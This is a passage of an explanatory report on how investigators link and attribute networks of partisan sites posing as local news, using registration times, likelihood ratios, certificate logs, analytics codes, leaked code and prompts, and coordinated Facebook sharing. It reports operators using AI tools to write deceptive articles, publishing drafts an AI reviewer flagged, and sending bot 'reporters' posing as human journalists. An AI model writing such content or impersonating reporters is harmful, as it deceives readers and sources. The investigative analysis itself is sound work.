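Shared servers, tracking codes and registration records can't establish who decides what each site publishes. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission, dismissed in 2019, described LGIS as hiring Locality Labs to prepare content while keeping full editorial control. By 2022, according to a later Tow Center investigation in CJR, non-profits and political action committees were using Metric Media's extended network for a range of campaign services. A new site on one of the network's servers might therefore belong to a client.

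### Thirty-seven sites on one day

Seven years after the Tow Center's search, registration times revealed a much smaller network. On 30 October 2026, the public radio network NPR reported on 37 sites that mostly promoted Democratic candidates, some of which ChatGPT had used as sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026).

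Most of the 37 sites were openly partisan, but ten posed as local news outlets, each devoted to one Democrat in a competitive House race. The *Kalamazoo Beacon* promised reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th district. Without the links between the sites, a reader of the *Beacon* would see only a small local site unusually focused on one politician.

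The security company VisionHeight identified the group. The company mainly sells software that maps connections among servers, web addresses and certificates so that customers can block hackers. Registration and certificate records showed that the operator had set up all 37 sites on 15 September and had registered all but one within eight minutes. Andreas Sjöstedt, who co-founded the forensics firm Erebus and had no part in VisionHeight's analysis, gathered the same kinds of records. His work is a useful check on the times, but it adds less support for the conclusion that one operator was responsible, because both analyses used the same public data.

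The evidence that a language model wrote the articles is much weaker. VisionHeight inferred possible AI use from the number of articles the sites posted in batches in September and October. But people also write articles in advance and upload them together, and one person could easily write 16 stories in six weeks. Writing for all 37 sites would take more work, but a small campaign staff could do it.

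Nobody has publicly identified the operator, and NPR could not find or reach them. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted, told NPR that she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign organisation for the House, denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic political action committees did not respond. Registration records firmly link the sites to one another but have not identified the operator, whereas in 2019 registration records led to Timpone.

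### The likelihood ratio

Almost any two websites have something in common, so an investigator needs a way to tell a telling match from a trivial one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if two sites share an operator than if they do not:

likelihood ratio = P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 means the match provides no evidence, because it is equally common in both cases.

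If two unrelated sites were registered on the same date, and every minute of the day is equally likely, their registration times will fall within eight minutes of each other about 1.1 per cent of the time, because eight minutes either side of a given time make up 16 of the day's 1,440 minutes. People usually order web addresses in one sitting, so we assume a 90 per cent chance that the times are this close if a single operator registered both sites. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.011, or about 80.

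The ratio multiplies whatever odds the investigator had before looking up the times:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the two sites' subject matter suggested odds of 1 to 10 that they shared an operator, the registration times would raise those odds to about 8 to 1. The likelihood ratio of 80 is somewhat high, because people register domains mostly while they are awake. If all the day's registrations fell within twelve hours, chance matches would be twice as common and the ratio would be about 40.

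A shared registration date is also evidence that two sites have the same operator. Two unrelated sites registered in the same year share a date about once in 365 times. If half of the pairs of sites run by one operator share a date, the likelihood ratio for the date is 0.5 × 365, or about 180, and the ratio for date and time together is about 15,000.

With 36 sites, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation. If 36 unrelated people each registered an address on 15 September, the chance that all the registrations would fall within some eight-minute span is roughly 36 × (1/180)³⁵, where 1/180 is eight minutes as a share of the day. That is about 4 in 10⁷⁸.

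These calculations assume that the investigator found the sites some other way, such as by noticing that they promoted similar candidates, and then looked up their registration times. If the search began with a list of every address registered in a particular eight minutes, all of them would match by design. If people register 100,000 addresses on an ordinary day, about 550 would fall in any eight minutes, nearly all of them unrelated. The investigator would then have to link the sites by their subject matter, because several hundred random new addresses are unlikely to include dozens of sites promoting candidates in the same elections.

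### A private code and a crowded server

CJR looked up two websites, one hosted by Squarespace and one by Wix, which both let customers build a site without programming. Each site's IP address served more than five million domains. A match on such an address means only that two publishers chose the same popular service. Parked domains, which someone has registered without building a site, also share IP addresses, because registrars assign those addresses automatically.

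An invented example shows how much this matters. An investigator compares one known pink slime site with 10,000 other local news sites, 50 of which have the same operator. The percentages are assumptions, except in the second row, which uses the registration figures worked out above.

| Match with the known site | Same operator, out of 50 | Unrelated, out of 9,950 | Likelihood ratio | Share of matches that are right |
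|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same private analytics code | 40 (80%) | 1 (0.01%) | 8,000 | 98% |
| Registered within eight minutes on the same day | about 23 (45%) | fewer than 1 (0.003%) | 15,000 | 99% |
| Launched in the same six months | 50 (100%) | about 498 (5%) | 20 | 9% |
| Same IP address at a popular hosting company | 40 (80%) | about 498 (5%) | 16 | 7% |

The shared hosting address and the private code each appear on 40 of the operator's 50 sites, but many more unrelated sites share the address, so nearly all matches on it are wrong, unlike matches on the code. A feature 16 times as common on the operator's sites as on unrelated ones raises the chance of a link from 0.5 per cent to 7 per cent. That can justify a closer look at a site, but publishing the site's name on that basis would usually be a mistake.

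The launch dates of Lincoln Media's titles are evidence of about this strength. *Not so local news*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that the company had set up outlets aimed at Georgia, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Los Angeles in late 2023 and early 2024. Many unrelated political sites also start in the months before a presidential election, so the 5 per cent in the table is probably too low for these outlets. ISD could link the sites without the dates because some of them named Lincoln Media in their privacy policies.

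An IP address is much stronger evidence when few sites use it. If a server hosts twenty sites and all are local news titles, sharing its address may be nearly as strong evidence as sharing a private tracking code. That is why the Tow Center's 25 addresses were informative while the Squarespace and Wix addresses were not.

Private codes can also mislead. A freelance web designer may use one analytics account for every client. Someone who copies a whole page from another site may copy the tracking code too, so a match between a suspicious site and a genuine newspaper may mean only that the suspicious site copied the newspaper's pages. Rates like the 0.01 per cent in the table are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how often such accidents happen among local news sites.

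### Several matches from one sitting

Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A new website's records often aren't, because they are all created during the same setup.

Many hosting companies request a certificate automatically as soon as a customer sets up a site, so two unrelated people who registered addresses at about the same time would often receive certificates at about the same time. Suppose two sites were registered within eight minutes of each other and also got their certificates within eight minutes of each other. If this certificate match occurred in 30 per cent of unrelated pairs registered that close together, and in 90 per cent of such pairs with one operator, the certificates would have a ratio of 0.90/0.30, or 3. Multiplying this by the ratio of 80 for the registration times gives a total of 240. Giving the certificates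 a ratio of 80 as well would overstate the total as 80 × 80, or 6,400.

The same goes for the registrar and the server. Some companies sell an address, hosting and a certificate as a package, so one choice determines all three. Certificate renewals months later also follow from the original date, so they aren't new evidence. Free certificates commonly last 90 days, and sites that got theirs on the same day will tend to renew at about the same time.

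A more serious problem is that the likelihood ratio above compares a common operator with coincidence, when a common contractor is a more realistic alternative. If several campaigns had hired the same consultant to build their websites, the consultant could have registered all the addresses in eight minutes on 15 September. Matching certificates, servers and registrars would be just as likely under that explanation as under a single hidden operator, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1, and adding more records from the same day would not help distinguish the two.

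Evidence from different times and different decisions is more useful than matches that could all have been made in one session. The Tow Center's sites ranged from one launched in 2004 to Metric Media's titles of 2019, and the codes came from accounts with several separate services. Putting the same Quantcast code on old and new sites required access to both, which shows a lasting working relationship. That relationship also fits Timpone's account of a supplier and its customers, which only records of ownership and payment could test.

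### Hidden owners, visible dates

Registration records were once the easiest way to find an operator's name. By 2019, CJR noted, hidden registrants were becoming more common, especially because of recent European regulation. Registrars had removed most personal details from public view in response to the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Many also offer to list their own details in place of the owner's. Registrars still hold the details the customer entered, which may be false, and a court can order them to hand these over.

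The change has hurt attribution much more than linking. Companies that collected old registration records still sell access to them, so a name that was public in 2012 can be found today, as can the names of owners who never hid them. A site registered in 2026 may never have had a public name. The registration time and registrar remain visible, and those were enough to link the 37 sites.

The registration date can also expose a false history at a single site. The *Alaska Navigator* registered its address on 20 March 2026 but carries an article dated January 2026, News From The States reports. According to the site's source code, someone added the article with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. The site belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned non-profit that runs at least five similar sites in states with important Senate races. One Nation discloses its ownership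 in small, faint type at the bottom of the page.

An article can be older than its web address without any deception, because newspapers sometimes change addresses and bring their archives with them. But a paper that had moved would have an earlier address, and the Internet Archive would probably have copies of the site there. The tool makes the *Navigator* case stronger.

Registration dates are a less reliable signal when a network uses lapsed addresses. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of AI-written sites, many at addresses that had held legitimate content until their owners stopped renewing them. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died. Addresses bought at auction can keep their original registration dates, so 200 sites under one operator may show 200 different dates. Addresses the operator registers afresh get new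 dates, but these depend partly on when each address became available.

*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) points out that visitors generally can't see when an address changes owner. It presents EchoLoc, a system built to find malicious sites at re-registered addresses by examining DNS lookups on company networks. An investigator without such data can use the certificate logs. If an address has no new certificates for two years and then receives one in the same week as fifty other lapsed newspaper sites, the logs show a common relaunch that isn't visible in the registration dates.

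### Content delivery networks and new analytics codes

Server addresses have become less informative because many websites now use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of a site's pages on computers around the world and sends each visitor the nearest copy. This makes pages load faster and protects the site from attacks that flood it with traffic. It also hides the site's own server, because a DNS lookup returns an address that the network uses for large numbers of unrelated customers. Cloudflare, the best known of these companies, handles roughly a fifth of all websites.

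Behind a delivery network, the 450 sites of 2019 might have appeared to share addresses with thousands of honest publishers, and the Tow Center's server map would have been nearly useless. Old DNS records can still help if a site used its own server before joining the network, but a site that joined on its first day has no such history. VisionHeight advertises that checking addresses together with domains, certificates and the network that hosts them removes 70 to 80 per cent of the false alarms from delivery networks and similar services. That is a sales claim, but it does indicate how often an address alone misleads an analyst.

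Google Analytics codes lost part of their value for a different reason. In the older version of Analytics, a code such as UA-1234567-3 contained an account number followed by a number for the particular site, so anyone could see that a website with the code UA-1234567-9 belonged to the same account. In July 2023 Google stopped collecting data through the older version for most users. Codes in its replacement begin with "G-", followed by letters and digits that do not show the account.

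Two sites with separate codes in one account therefore no longer look related. They still match if the operator used one code for both, as several of the Timpone companies did. Archived pages preserve the older codes, so investigators can still link sites that were running before the change. Networks launched since then are harder to link this way. Advertising codes remain more useful because the page has to include the number of the account that the advertising service pays.

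Certificate logs are the only record in this group that has become more useful since the early pink slime investigations. They cover nearly every new site, because even a publisher who hides the registrant's name and uses a content delivery network needs a certificate. If the network requests the certificate itself, the entry reflects the network's procedures more than the publisher's, but it still shows the site's address and when the certificate was issued.

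### Markers that do not depend on the text

Privacy law, faster page delivery and a redesigned analytics service weakened these markers, not language models. An operator who replaces a petrol-price template with fluent, varied articles does not change the registration record, the certificate log or the DNS history. The Houston classifier lost much of its accuracy when a model rewrote the articles, but the same rewriting would not affect the New Relic match on Bengani's 138 sites.

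AI may weaken these markers indirectly by making it easier to run many sites separately. Operators share servers and accounts because separate ones mean more bills, passwords and work. For 450 sites in 2019, the extra work would have been considerable. Axios reports that AI tools have sharply reduced the cost and time needed to build a large group of scam sites. Software that can write the articles can increasingly do the administrative work too, so sites could share fewer servers and accounts than they did when one small team had to maintain them all by hand.

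This is not yet happening consistently in the networks uncovered in 2026. The fraudsters in the Axios case gathered domains with long, unrelated histories, so registration dates are a poor guide to their network. But the operator of the House-race sites, who may also have used AI for the articles, registered 36 domains in eight minutes.

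## Traces in a site's code

A website's files also contain evidence. To show a page, a browser has to download its code, which anyone can read.

Investigators look for two kinds of trace in a site's code. The first is shared code, such as a common design or the same program files, which can link sites to one another. The second is leftovers, which are parts of the article-producing system that the operator published by accident, such as an editing form or a prompt. Leftovers are mainly evidence that a language model wrote the text.

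### Comparing the files

A web page usually consists of HTML, which holds the text and structure; CSS, which sets colours and layout; and JavaScript programs, which run in the browser. An investigator can compare two sites' files with the shingle method used on articles, or reduce each file to a hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. Some search engines index source code, so an investigator who notices an unusual line can look for other sites that contain it.

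Most of the code on almost any site comes from people other than its publisher. A publisher picks a platform such as WordPress, adds a ready-made design called a theme, and installs plug-ins for things like contact forms. The small part that someone wrote or changed for a publisher's own sites, such as a custom script, an odd file name or a developer's mistake, distinguishes them from other sites.

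### The South Florida Standard

In the spring of 2026 the *South Florida Standard* published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Its reporters did not exist, and much of its copy seems to have been AI rewrites of stories from *Florida Politics*, a genuine news site. When The Florida Trib, a news outlet in the state, asked who ran the *Standard*, unnamed administrators replied that it had no corporate owner and that they were building up its standing with search engines so that they could sell it.

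The Trib then asked Casey Frechette, who teaches journalism at the University of South Florida and has worked in web development for twenty years, to examine the code. Payne reports that Frechette was "99% confident" that the *Standard*, the *Charleston Sentinel* in South Carolina and the *San Francisco Download*, a technology site, came from the same source code and had the same operator. The local news sites' code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients bury unwanted search results. The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, later acknowledged responsibility for the *Standard*.

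Frechette's 99 per cent figure is an expert's judgement, not a calculation. Shared source code alone would not justify it, since a developer can sell one design to three publishers. But the three sites also had overlapping lists of invented reporters, which a common developer would not explain. At least nine of these reporters had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud. Chapin's admission removed most of the remaining doubt.

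Chapin called the *Standard* a six-month experiment to learn how a site gains authority with search engines on a particular place and why his clients' unwanted results were so persistent. Archived copies show that the *San Francisco Download* had been running since 2023. At times that year, every reporter on its home page shared a name with someone convicted of fraud, including Chapin, who pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors. The administrators had told the Trib that an AI system generated the names at random and that any matches were coincidences, which is hard to believe when every name on the home page matches. In a webinar, Chapin had advised people with convictions to publish new material to push down old search results. A staff biography under someone's name could serve that purpose, but the Trib does not report that any of the people whose names appeared had hired him, and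 Chapin would not discuss clients.

Chapin said he set up 17 such sites, which together had more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors a page. He said the experiment had not worked very well because search engines could distinguish a fake outlet from *The New York Times*.

The code comparison linked three of the 17 sites. Frechette examined sites that the Trib already suspected, which is where comparing code works best. Finding the others would have required searching the whole web for a distinctive piece of the code, and Chapin did not provide a full list.

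### Common designs and copied ones

Popular designs produce many false links, as popular hosting companies do. Suppose 2 per cent of local news sites use a particular WordPress theme, and one operator uses it on 90 per cent of its sites. A match on the theme then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45. But among 10,000 other local sites, 50 of them run by the same operator, only 18 per cent of the matches would be correct. Nearly all matches on a custom script written for the operator's own sites would be correct, as with a private tracking code.

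An unusual combination of common parts can also suggest a link between sites. If one site in 50 uses a particular theme, and one in 20 of those has a particular set of eight plug-ins, only one site in 1,000 has both. However, web designers tend to install the same plug-ins for every client, so a match may lead to a designer who has nothing to do with the articles.

Some operators copy another site's design on purpose, so appearance alone can wrongly suggest that two sites share an owner. In the Russian Doppelganger campaign, a fake *Washington Post* site reproduced the real one almost exactly, including its graphic style, according to a US government affidavit quoted in DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024).

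Operators also copy supporting files such as ads.txt, a public list of the companies allowed to sell a site's advertising space. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, found nearly identical ads.txt files across Synthetic Echo, a network of AI-generated sites that misused news publishers' brands. Long lists that match line for line suggest copying, although honest sites that use the same advertising agency can also have matching lists.

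AI coding tools may make shared design weaker evidence that sites have the same operator. An operator can easily ask for a different design for every site, so sites with one operator will match less often. Chapin showed a reporter how a $10 web address and a short prompt could produce a complete local news site, with staff and articles, in 15 minutes. Unrelated people who give the same tool a similar prompt will also probably get sites with similar components and layouts, so accidental matches will become more common. If the share of the operator's sites that match fell from 90 to 40 per cent, and the share of unrelated sites that match rose from 2 to 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 8.

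Operators varied their designs before these tools existed. In 2021 the fraud-detection firm DeepSee found that some websites built to show many advertisements appeared to change their appearance, according to Adalytics' *Using network analysis to identify related websites*. Operators also may not vary their sites even when it is easy to do so. Chapin could have had new code written for each site, but at least three of them still shared code.

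### How Acutus published its own editing system

Many newer websites make it easy to publish internal material by accident because they send the browser a program that builds the pages there. If the developer includes the editing screens in that program, every visitor downloads them, even though no public page displays them. The program then requests the articles from the server as data, and if the server returns complete records, the visitor also receives any internal notes they contain. On an older site, the server assembles each page and sends the finished result, so the staff's editing software stays on the server.

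Both mistakes occurred at *The Wire by Acutus*, a site that launched on 29 December 2025 and promised independent reporting. It presented itself as a wire service covering national politics and industry, not as a local paper, but it concealed its operator as pink slime sites do. In April 2026 one of its reporters, "Michael Chen", emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, had received an email from Chen in February, according to its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

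Calvin forwarded the message to The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Its executive director found no sign of a reporter called Michael Chen at Acutus. Johnston (2026) reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the detector Pangram labelled 69 per cent of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

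The site's public files provided evidence that did not depend on the detector.

| In the public files | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A form for background facts and interview questions, with a "Generate Story Draft" button | The software could write articles | Whether the operator used it for a particular article |
| A field called "aiOriginalText" next to suggested edits | A model wrote at least some of the drafts | How much a person changed |
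| The times at which someone dealt with an AI reviewer's objections, typically 44 seconds from first to last, with publication 10 seconds later | Checking at that stage was slight | Whether anyone had read the article earlier |
| References to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent" | The operator had planned for software to interview people | Whether software or a person sent the emails from Chen |

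The data feed is stronger evidence than the form because it contained records of individual articles. Newspapers that use AI openly could have a similar form, and a button shows only what the software can do. The feed also contained the AI reviewer's verdict on each article. The verdict was "needs_revision" for 42 of the 94 articles, and the operator published all 42 anyway.

Outsiders can rarely see how much human oversight a site has, but the timestamps in Acutus's feed show that whoever approved the articles usually spent less than a minute on the reviewer's objections.

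Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* attributes the exposure to "vibe-coding", or having an AI tool write software and accepting the result with little checking. Neither that article nor Johnston's shows that an AI tool wrote the site's code. If the explanation is right, though, the tools that make designs more varied may also leave more of a site's inner workings publicly visible.

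### From the code to the funders

Johnston found no owner named in the code. The evidence for who was behind Acutus comes mostly from outside the code, and it gets weaker at each step of the argument.

The best-supported link is between Acutus and Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written one and shared another. Acutus quoted Hynes as a source in one article without mentioning any connection. The site also covered New Hampshire, where Hynes lives, a surprising amount, and many of its articles favoured industries and trade groups on Novus's public client list.

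In the data feed, the internal source list for an article attacking the companies that manage prescription drug benefits for insurers included "PhRMA statements". The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, which is the drug manufacturers' trade group and a Novus client. But PhRMA's statements are public, and any writer on the subject might have used them.

Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums if they spend them independently of candidates. Leading the Future's main funders are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15 per cent of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they tended to make the super PAC's arguments. Johnston inferred that Leading the Future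 appeared to be funding the site.

This inference requires three things: that Novus ran Acutus, that Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles, and that it did so for Leading the Future. If each were 70 per cent likely given those before it, all three together would be about 34 per cent likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A public relations firm has many clients, and the AI articles could have been for another one. Johnston reports technical similarities between Leading the Future's websites and those of other Targeted Victory clients, but none between those sites and Acutus. He also has a stake in the dispute, since he writes that an anonymous account belonging to the same political operation had targeted him.

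Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, and OpenAI did not answer his questions before publication. Johnston's article includes no response from anyone it names. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI have since distanced themselves from the site. It includes no response from Novus or Hynes either.

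OpenAI and Leading the Future have said more about their relationship with each other than about Acutus. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesperson for the super PAC said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Yet Nathan Leamer, who runs its non-profit arm, Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders. OpenAI denied any involvement with Build American AI. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that Brockman and his wife supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct the super PAC's activities.

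Others soon dropped Johnston's qualifier "appears". Ten days after the article came out, although the evidence had not changed, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, announced that the research had exposed Leading the Future as being behind the site.

Leftover code can sometimes point directly to a payer. Columbia Journalism Review found that the source code of a *Morning Mirror* advertisement referred to files on an advertising agency's client portal. The file names contained "FwdMaj", short for Forward Majority, a super PAC that supports Democrats in state legislative races. Agency staff name files for their own convenience, so an abbreviation like this is better evidence of the client's identity than two shared posts on X. However, whoever paid for the advertisement may not run the outlet.

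### AutoBait's prompts

Acutus was a single site, so the traces in its code could not link it to other sites. DoubleVerify found traces in a network of more than 200 AI-written sites, many at lapsed web addresses, which Axios also reported. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), DoubleVerify researchers writing in *DV Exclusive*, named the network AutoBait and describe its sites as looking like independent lifestyle blogs but existing to earn advertising money. The operators had left their article generator's settings, including the full text of the prompts, in the sites' JavaScript.

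The main prompt produces slide shows and has blanks for the article's title, the minimum length of the introduction and the number of slides. Every slide must have a heading of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words that raises an alarm or promises relief, and the most shocking slides must come first. Other prompts produce quizzes and pictures. The pictures must look like casual phone photos, and any person in them should be a woman of 30 or over unless the article calls for someone else.

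Nagornov and colleagues put the cost at 4 cents a slide. The longest articles had 56 slides, which comes to $2.24 a page. Each slide could carry eight advertisements that changed every few seconds. They report that the network showed tens of millions of advertisements.

DoubleVerify sells a tool that keeps clients' ads off such sites, so it benefits when the threat looks large. But it published the code, so readers can check its claims about the prompts. It did not name the operators or say how many of the 200 sites contained the prompts.

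### A prompt in place of a template

AutoBait's prompt and Metric Media's petrol-price template both let one operator mass-produce articles. The template fixes the sentences, while a model following AutoBait's prompt writes new ones each time from the same instructions. The repetition is then in the system that generates the text rather than in the published text, and if that system is visible, it can link sites as the templates did.

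A long private prompt can be very strong evidence of a link between sites because it contains its author's mistakes. AutoBait's main prompt has a stray letter "h" after the blank for the introduction's length. Its quiz prompt asks for three possible answers and then numbers them from 0 to 3, which makes four. Two people writing separately would be very unlikely to make both mistakes, so finding them on two sites would mean the prompts had a common source.

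A common source may still be a supplier with several customers, as Journatic was for its newspaper clients. Someone could sell an article generator, along with its prompts, to any number of site owners. A match is also weaker evidence since DoubleVerify published the prompts on 4 March 2026, because anyone can now copy them, including their mistakes. A match between pages that the Internet Archive saved before that date is much stronger evidence than a match between new sites.

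One of the scores in Acutus's article records has no description, only the label "acutus". If a second site's feed had the same label and the same review categories, the two sites would almost certainly be running the same software, even if all their articles were different.

Even when the prompt is hidden, its instructions may show in the format of the articles, such as the length of their paragraphs. Suppose 30 per cent of the paragraphs in ordinary slide shows have 50 to 70 words. If lengths varied independently, the chance of all 20 paragraphs in an article falling in that range would be 0.3²⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. An investigator could therefore search for sites whose articles keep to the same unusual limits, whatever their subject.

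The evidence would be much weaker than that figure suggests. Models often miss word limits, and an editor who sets one for human writers gets the same regularity. Operators were giving human writers formulas long before they used models. The 51 Democratic-aligned local sites that Axios uncovered in 2022 each ran slanted political stories among local news from other outlets and short items on sports teams and attractions. Many small papers have a similar mix without the slant.

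AutoBait can't be used to test whether the structure of articles can link sites, because its sites also published the same articles and pictures, and simple text matching would have linked them. A harder test would be a network that used one prompt to write different articles for each site, but DoubleVerify did not report one.

### How often operators leave such traces

Operators leave these traces only when they are careless. Examples include the chatbot error messages that NewsGuard searched for in 2023 and the dummy-content tool that News From The States reported in the *Alaska Navigator*'s code. DoubleVerify says it identified thousands of AI-generated sites in the first weeks of 2026, but it called its view into AutoBait's system rare. Most operators apparently keep their prompts on a server, where visitors cannot read them. Clean code is therefore almost no evidence either way, because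 the site may be genuine or its developer may have been more careful.

An automated search for leftover prompts would also flag honest publishers, because many newspapers now have chatbots or article-summarising tools, and some of their prompts may reach the reader's browser too. A person usually has to review what each prompt asks for. A request to summarise the article is harmless, but a request to write it is strong evidence of deception if the site credits the article to a named reporter.

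Traces in a site's code are also useful only if someone looks for them. Acutus's editing system was open to every visitor while the site published 94 articles, but few people visited, and Johnston read the code only because of an odd email. The *South Florida Standard* drew scrutiny because its reporters did not seem to exist. In both cases, an easier check raised enough suspicion to justify reading the code.

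Operators can remove evidence in a site's code faster than they can remove registration records or certificate logs, which other companies keep. After the Trib's first questions, the *Standard*'s administrators deleted staff biographies and then took the site offline. The Internet Archive still had copies of its pages, but it is less likely to hold a data feed such as Acutus's, which no public page links to. An investigator who finds such a feed therefore needs to save it before asking the operator about it.

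## Coordinated sharing, paid promotion and chatbot citations

Operators also have to bring readers to their sites. *Comparison of Online Maneuvers by Authentic and Inauthentic Local News Organizations* (Lepird and Carley, 2023) cites Stanford research that found Facebook accounted for 23.4 per cent of visits to pink slime sites in 2020, more than any other social network. A Facebook post shows who shared a link and when, whatever software wrote the article. But an operator whose articles reach readers through search engines and chatbots may not need to post on social media.

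### Accounts that post the same links together

In coordinated link sharing, several accounts repeatedly post the same links within an unusually short time of each other. Two strangers occasionally post the same article seconds apart, but they seldom do so with ten different articles from little-known sites.

An investigator starts with a set of links, such as every article on a suspected network, and collects the public posts that contain each one, along with the account and time of each post. For each link, software records every pair of accounts that posted it within a set number of seconds of each other. If a pair does this with enough different links, the software connects the two accounts. Accounts connected directly or through other accounts form a cluster.

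In an invented example, four Facebook pages post the same links in one day. Pages A, B and C have the names of county newspapers, and page D belongs to a local history society.

| Link | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:00 | 9:00:12 | 9:00:20 | 9:41:05 |
| 2 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:08 | 12:00:30 | did not post |
| 3 | 15:30:00 | 15:30:15 | 15:34:00 | 15:30:25 |
| 4 | 18:00:00 | 18:20:00 | 18:00:10 | 19:05:00 |

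With a threshold of 33 seconds, A and B match on links 1, 2 and 3; A and C on links 1, 2 and 4; and B and C on links 1 and 2. Page D matches A and B once each, on link 3. If the investigator requires at least two matches per pair, the cluster contains A, B and C but not D. With a threshold of 10 seconds, no pair matches more than once, so there is no cluster.

Some researchers simply pick a time threshold. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for accounts spreading propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The search linked accounts that had retweeted the same post within 10 seconds of its appearance.

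*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) derives the threshold from the data instead. Its researchers measured the gaps between shares of the same link and found that a mixture of two kinds of sharing fitted them best. In the fast kind the average gap was 9.95 seconds, and in the slow kind it was 227.45 seconds. Each kind has a curve showing how likely gaps of different lengths are. If the two kinds are equally common, the curves cross at

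t = ln(μ₂/μ₁) / (1/μ₁ − 1/μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages. That gives 3.13/0.0961, or about 33 seconds. A shorter gap is more likely to come from fast sharing, and a longer one from slow sharing.

About 13 per cent of the slow gaps are also shorter than 33 seconds, so a page that never coordinates will sometimes appear to. The researchers therefore counted a page or group as routinely coordinated only if its share of fast links was significantly above 13.34 per cent. If an uncoordinated page posts 20 links, the probability that 8 or more are fast is about 0.3 per cent. A page with 8 fast links therefore looks convincing on its own, but among 10,000 uncoordinated pages that each posted 20 links, about 28 would have 8 or more fast ones.

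The 33-second threshold comes from vaccine posts, which many people share. If an article on a county news site gets only five shares in a week, two of them within 33 seconds would be much more surprising than among vaccine posts. An investigator should recalculate the threshold for each kind of material.

In larger networks, a few stray links can join separate clusters, so researchers need a way to split them. *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* (2023) links Facebook groups that shared coordinated posts, then uses software to look for sets of groups with more links among themselves than chance would produce.

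Coordinated sharing mainly links accounts, and connects websites only indirectly, when the same cluster of accounts keeps promoting several sites that claim to be independent. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, cites work that uses the signal to find sources of problematic information on Facebook. In that work, investigators follow the accounts to websites that nobody had yet examined.

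### What pink slime pages post on Facebook

Lepird and Carley compared how Facebook pages shared pink slime and genuine local news. Using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers search public posts, they collected up to 1,000 of the most recent posts linking to each site. This produced 285,640 posts linking to 1,238 pink slime sites and 49,969 posts linking to 50 local news sites owned by chains such as Gannett and McClatchy.

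Nearly every genuine site reached the limit of 1,000 posts, while the pink slime sites averaged about 230. Election posts linking to genuine sites got an average of 27.2 likes, compared with 7.3 for those linking to pink slime sites. Likes varied widely within both groups, with a few popular posts accounting for much of each total.

Lepird and Carley also joined any two pages that had linked to the same site. Only 2 per cent of the possible pairs were connected. When they instead mapped the pages by the state each site covered, the genuine news network was slightly denser than the pink slime one, with 15 per cent of possible connections compared with 12 per cent, so dense sharing was not a sign of pink slime. These maps had no time limit, so two pages could count as connected even if they had posted links to the same site years apart. Lepird and Carley acknowledge that a connection does not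 show that the pages knew of each other.

Software that sorted the posts into 16 persuasion tactics also failed to separate the two kinds of news cleanly. It labeled more than half the posts in each group "distract", which means drawing attention to a different topic. A byline provided one useful link, because the writer of an article on an LGIS site in Illinois had also written for a Metric Media site aimed at Grand Haven, Michigan.

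Most Metric Media sites had their own Facebook pages, which is a problem for detecting coordinated link sharing, because the method needs several accounts to post the same link. If 100 pages each post their own site's copy of one templated story, they post 100 different links, and the software finds no match even if all the posts appear in the same second.

An investigator could compare headlines or captions instead of links. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities* notes that existing tools can look for accounts that post identical or similar text. But a language model can easily give every page a different headline and caption. The pages would still post at matching times, although timing alone is weak evidence when thousands of unrelated pages post every minute.

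Link sharing is a better signal for detecting operations that use many accounts for each site. The Cambodia-linked business mentioned earlier had more than 500 Facebook pages for 39 websites, or about 13 pages a site. Even if every page had posted a different model-written caption, matching links and posting times would still have connected them.

### Fans, newsrooms and missing data

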